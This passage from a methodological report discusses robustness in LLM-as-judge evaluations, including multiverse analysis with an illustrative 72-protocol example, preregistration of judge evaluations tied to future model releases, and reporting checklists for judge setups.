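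Both methods depend on which options the researcher includes. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that options are interchangeable only if there is good reason to think they answer the same question equally well. If two sound analyses find an effect and ten poor ones miss it, a count of the results makes the effect look fragile. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, also warn that large or poorly justified sets of alternatives can hide meaningful effects. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity ratings, one badly labelled scale made the choice of scale look far more important than it did without that scale.

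Thomas and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that a researcher who wants a result to look robust can pick alternatives that agree with it. Stability across a hand-picked set does not show that the result would hold under the options left out. Choosing the options in advance and giving a reason for each helps with both problems, though it cannot establish which options are good.

Yorke's eight sets of instructions form a small multiverse and show why counting results is not enough. The average scores ranged from 49.4 to 53.9, with four above 50 and four below. All four below 50 came from setups that asked for the label alone, so the even split reflects that one choice. A reader who has a view on whether to ask for the label alone does not need to treat the result as inconclusive.

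There is some evidence that people draw better-grounded conclusions when they see alternative analyses. In an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 48 people read AI-generated data analyses. Participants relied less on an extreme result when they saw other analyses alongside it, and they rarely thought of specific alternatives on their own. Showing nine analyses instead of three added little. The researchers treated beliefs near the middle of the range as less misleading, which makes sense only if the range itself is reasonable.

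### Seventy-two protocols from twelve runs

Much of a multiverse costs nothing extra in a judge evaluation, because many of the choices only rescore existing verdicts. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a candidate beats two comparable systems and considers these options:

- **Judge:** two models.
- **Judge prompt:** a standard prompt, an accuracy-first prompt and a label-only prompt.
- **Baseline:** system A or system B.
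- **Order rule:** the agreement rule, under which a win must hold in both orders, or the sign rule, under which a win and a tie make a win.
- **Tie rule:** half credit, dropping ties or counting them as non-wins.

These options give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 protocols. Only the judge, prompt and baseline require new verdicts, so 12 judging runs are enough, and each run yields six scores. With 500 prompts judged in both orders, each run takes 1,000 calls and all 12 take 12,000. The Arena-Hard paper reported a cost of $20 per run in 2024, and at that rate the 12 runs would cost about $240.

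The table shows invented half-credit scores. The first number in each cell uses the agreement rule and the second uses the sign rule.

| Judge and prompt | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| First judge, standard | 54, 55 | 51, 52 |
| First judge, accuracy-first | 53, 53 | 49, 49 |
| First judge, label only | 52, 52 | 47, 47 |
| Second judge, standard | 53, 53 | 49, 51 |
| Second judge, accuracy-first | 52, 53 | 48, 48 |
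| Second judge, label only | 51, 51 | 46, 46 |

The other two tie rules give 48 more scores. Suppose ties are so common that the candidate never wins outright on more than 49% of prompts. Then only 30 of the 72 scores exceed 50%, so the candidate appears to usually lose.

That count is misleading because it includes 24 protocols that treat ties as non-wins. None of them can produce a score above 50% here, even where the candidate won more prompts than it lost. Without them, 30 of 48 scores exceed 50%. This number still combines results against A and B, which support different claims. It also counts half credit and dropping ties separately, which adds no evidence because the two rules always give the same winner. Counting them once leaves 12 distinct results for each baseline, and the candidate leads A in all 12 and B in only three.

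The researcher should report the two baselines separately, give the score and interval from a main protocol chosen in advance, and show how much each choice affects the results. In this example, changing the baseline moves the average half-credit score by 4.1 points, the prompt by up to 3.3, the judge by 1.1 and the order rule by 0.4. The order rule has the smallest effect on the average, but it still determines the winner in the second judge's standard comparison with B, which is close. The researcher can also report the share of outright wins, labelled as a separate measure.

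The lead over A in all 12 results is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 12 use the same 500 prompts. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so a lucky selection of prompts could lift every score above 50. The researcher can adapt the specification-curve test to check for this. For each prompt, the researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the candidate and the baseline in all the stored verdicts on that prompt, then recalculates the 12 scores. The researcher repeats this procedure several thousand times. The share of repetitions in which the 12 scores average at least the observed 52.7 is a one-sided p-value for the whole set.

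This test requires no new calls, but it cannot detect a bias that both judges share. It also does not separate the effect of a prompt or judge from rerun noise. Running every setup twice would separate them, but would double the calls from 12,000 to 24,000. Ranking two candidates against the same baselines would also double the original 12,000, because the judges would have to grade both.

### Preregistration and registered reports

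A multiverse analysis shows readers the alternatives, and preregistration stops the researcher from quietly choosing among them after seeing the results. With a registered report, the journal also reviews the plan and agrees in principle to publish the study whatever it finds, so a positive result no longer helps the researcher get published.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of this gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses.

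In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found a similar contrast in large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their trials in advance. Medical care and trial methods also changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

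The evidence for ordinary preregistration, without a journal's commitment to publish, is weaker. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies typically had larger samples, but the comparison did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects among them.

A registration also helps only if someone compares it with the finished paper. In *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* (2023), Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues attributed an unusually high replication rate to preregistration and related practices. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, partly because they had not preregistered the analyses behind its central claim.

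Judge evaluations are also harder to preregister credibly than clinical trials, in which the data do not exist when the researcher registers the plan. A judge evaluation often uses stored answers and a judge that anyone can call, so a researcher could try 20 prompts before registering the best one.

Registration makes later changes easier to see. Han and Kim dropped a judge after registering, and their plan made the change visible. Bellibatlu and colleagues published their plan for handling multiple tests with its edit history, so readers can see when it changed. Neither record would show what the researchers tried before writing the first version of their plan.

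### Preregistering for the next model

In June 2026, Thomas and colleagues proposed a way to prevent such a search. The researcher develops the procedure on existing models, then registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible. The researcher then runs the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released after registration, so the prompt cannot have been tuned to that model.

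The registration must specify what counts as a readable output, how unreadable outputs will be handled, and when the researcher will abandon a model and wait for the next one. Ordinary plans leave these details out. An outsider should be able to tell from the text whether any new release qualifies.

Thomas and colleagues tested the proposal on their peer-review and food-diary tasks, neither of which contains a real effect. They ran their 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. Whenever a configuration produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released. The false effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries.

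The preregistered test mentioned earlier, in which six of seven previously successful configurations failed, followed the same procedure. Thomas and colleagues registered it in March 2026, and the first eligible release was Grok 4.20.

A researcher who games the procedure by registering whichever configuration has worked best so far can keep a false effect somewhat more often. When Thomas and colleagues simulated this strategy, the false effect still disappeared at least 60% of the time. When all the models came from one company, it disappeared at least 50% of the time, though this figure is based on few cases. They also created real effects in the diary data by resampling it, and the next model detected them about as often as the original model did when rerun. The median wait for a new release was ten days.

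These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a configuration succeeds anyway. The published results include the counts needed to calculate that rate.

| Task | False effects among all usable results | False effects when the configuration worked on the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 of 197 (12%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Food diaries | 44 of 184 (24%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

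On the diary task, a configuration that had worked on one model was barely more likely than any other to work on the next, as one would expect if most successes were luck. Only two of the 184 results reached the 59% needed for significance, while random guessing would produce about eight. The proposal would therefore have had very little p-hacking, in the usual sense, to prevent on this task.

On the review task, a configuration that had worked for one model was about twice as likely as average to work for another, so some configurations transfer between models. Four of the six that transferred gave the model ten reviews at once instead of one.

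On these numbers, the proposal removes most of the advantage of searching. It does not reduce the false-positive rate without any search, which was 24% for the diaries because the threshold was so low. Using a newer model without registering first would not help, because the researcher could search again. Four of the six models released after the registration produced a false effect under at least one configuration.

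Thomas and colleagues suggest that publication venues could encourage the method for judge evaluations too. But a prompt that exploits a bias common to most judges, such as a preference for long answers, would probably still work on the next judge. The next judge may also be worse than the current one. The new version of Mistral Small that gave 93% of research proposals the same score would pass a check for readable output, so the registration would need a separate test of whether the judge can tell good work from bad, which Thomas and colleagues' template allows.

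A researcher could also register several plans privately and reveal only the successful one. Some registries flag near-duplicate plans, and others make every plan public after a delay. These measures make the tactic riskier but don't rule it out.

### What the reporting rules ask for

Other proposals leave the researcher free to choose but require more disclosure. The most detailed is *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a checklist of 45 questions based on a review of the evaluation literature. The table compares it with three shorter sets of rules. The call counts assume 500 prompts judged in both orders.

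| Proposal | Main requirements | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Yorke | Alternative setups chosen in advance, each repeated unchanged; changes in scores and verdicts | 8,000 with three alternatives |
| Ayyagari | At least five reruns, more than one judge, intervals for changed verdicts, a list of unresolved neighbouring ranks | 10,000 with two judges |
| Yang, Hou and Yang | Number of usable items, tie rule, treatment of unreadable outputs, order reversal, intervals | 1,000, plus a test with padded answers |
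| Chehbouni and colleagues | Answers about purpose, criteria, tuning, scoring and validation | None beyond the evaluation and its validation |

Ayyagari calls the cost marginal compared with that of training the candidate. That is true for a large AI company, but a university group that only evaluates existing models would pay ten times its usual bill. Someone who relies on individual verdicts needs the reruns, but rerun noise is usually small for an average score. In that case, 10,000 calls spread over ten different combinations of judge and prompt would reveal more than running two combinations five times each.

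Following the rules from Yang, Hou and Yang is the easiest way to make a published number interpretable, because most of them only require the researcher to write down what the scoring script already does. However, readers still cannot tell from this information whether the researcher tried other scripts first.

Four questions in *LLJ Cards* address that gap. They cover which models, prompts and settings the researcher tested, whether the paper reports the results of that tuning, whether the criteria changed afterwards, and why the researcher stopped. Honest answers would show whether a result came from the first attempt or was the best of 27. But researchers fill in the checklist themselves, so they can leave out the other 26 attempts. Thomas and colleagues say checklists have had limited effect for this reason, though the work they cite is about ethics in design.

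Some checklists are written for particular fields. *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2025) offers business researchers a protocol for preregistering and reporting studies. The protocol also lists situations in which they should not rely on a judge, including high-stakes decisions about individuals. The checklist from the survey of text-generation papers includes validating the judge separately on each criterion, which would identify a judge that assesses overall quality well but fluency badly.

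Publishing the raw verdicts is also useful and requires no extra calls. Bellibatlu and colleagues released all 31,194 call records, and Yorke released the judge's output from every run. In the 72-protocol example, a reader with the verdicts from one run could calculate all six of its scores without knowing which order rule or tie rule the researcher preferred. Like checklists, published verdicts cover only the runs the researcher chooses to publish.

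No study appears to have tested whether evaluations that follow any of these reporting rules reach more accurate conclusions. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Thomas and colleagues' tasks with no real effect and from the experiment in which people relied less on an extreme analysis when they saw others. Researchers could test this directly by giving several teams the same stored answers, having half the teams follow a set of rules, and counting how often each half names the wrong winner. Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen on MMLU-Pro would suit this test because the benchmark's answer key shows which model is better.
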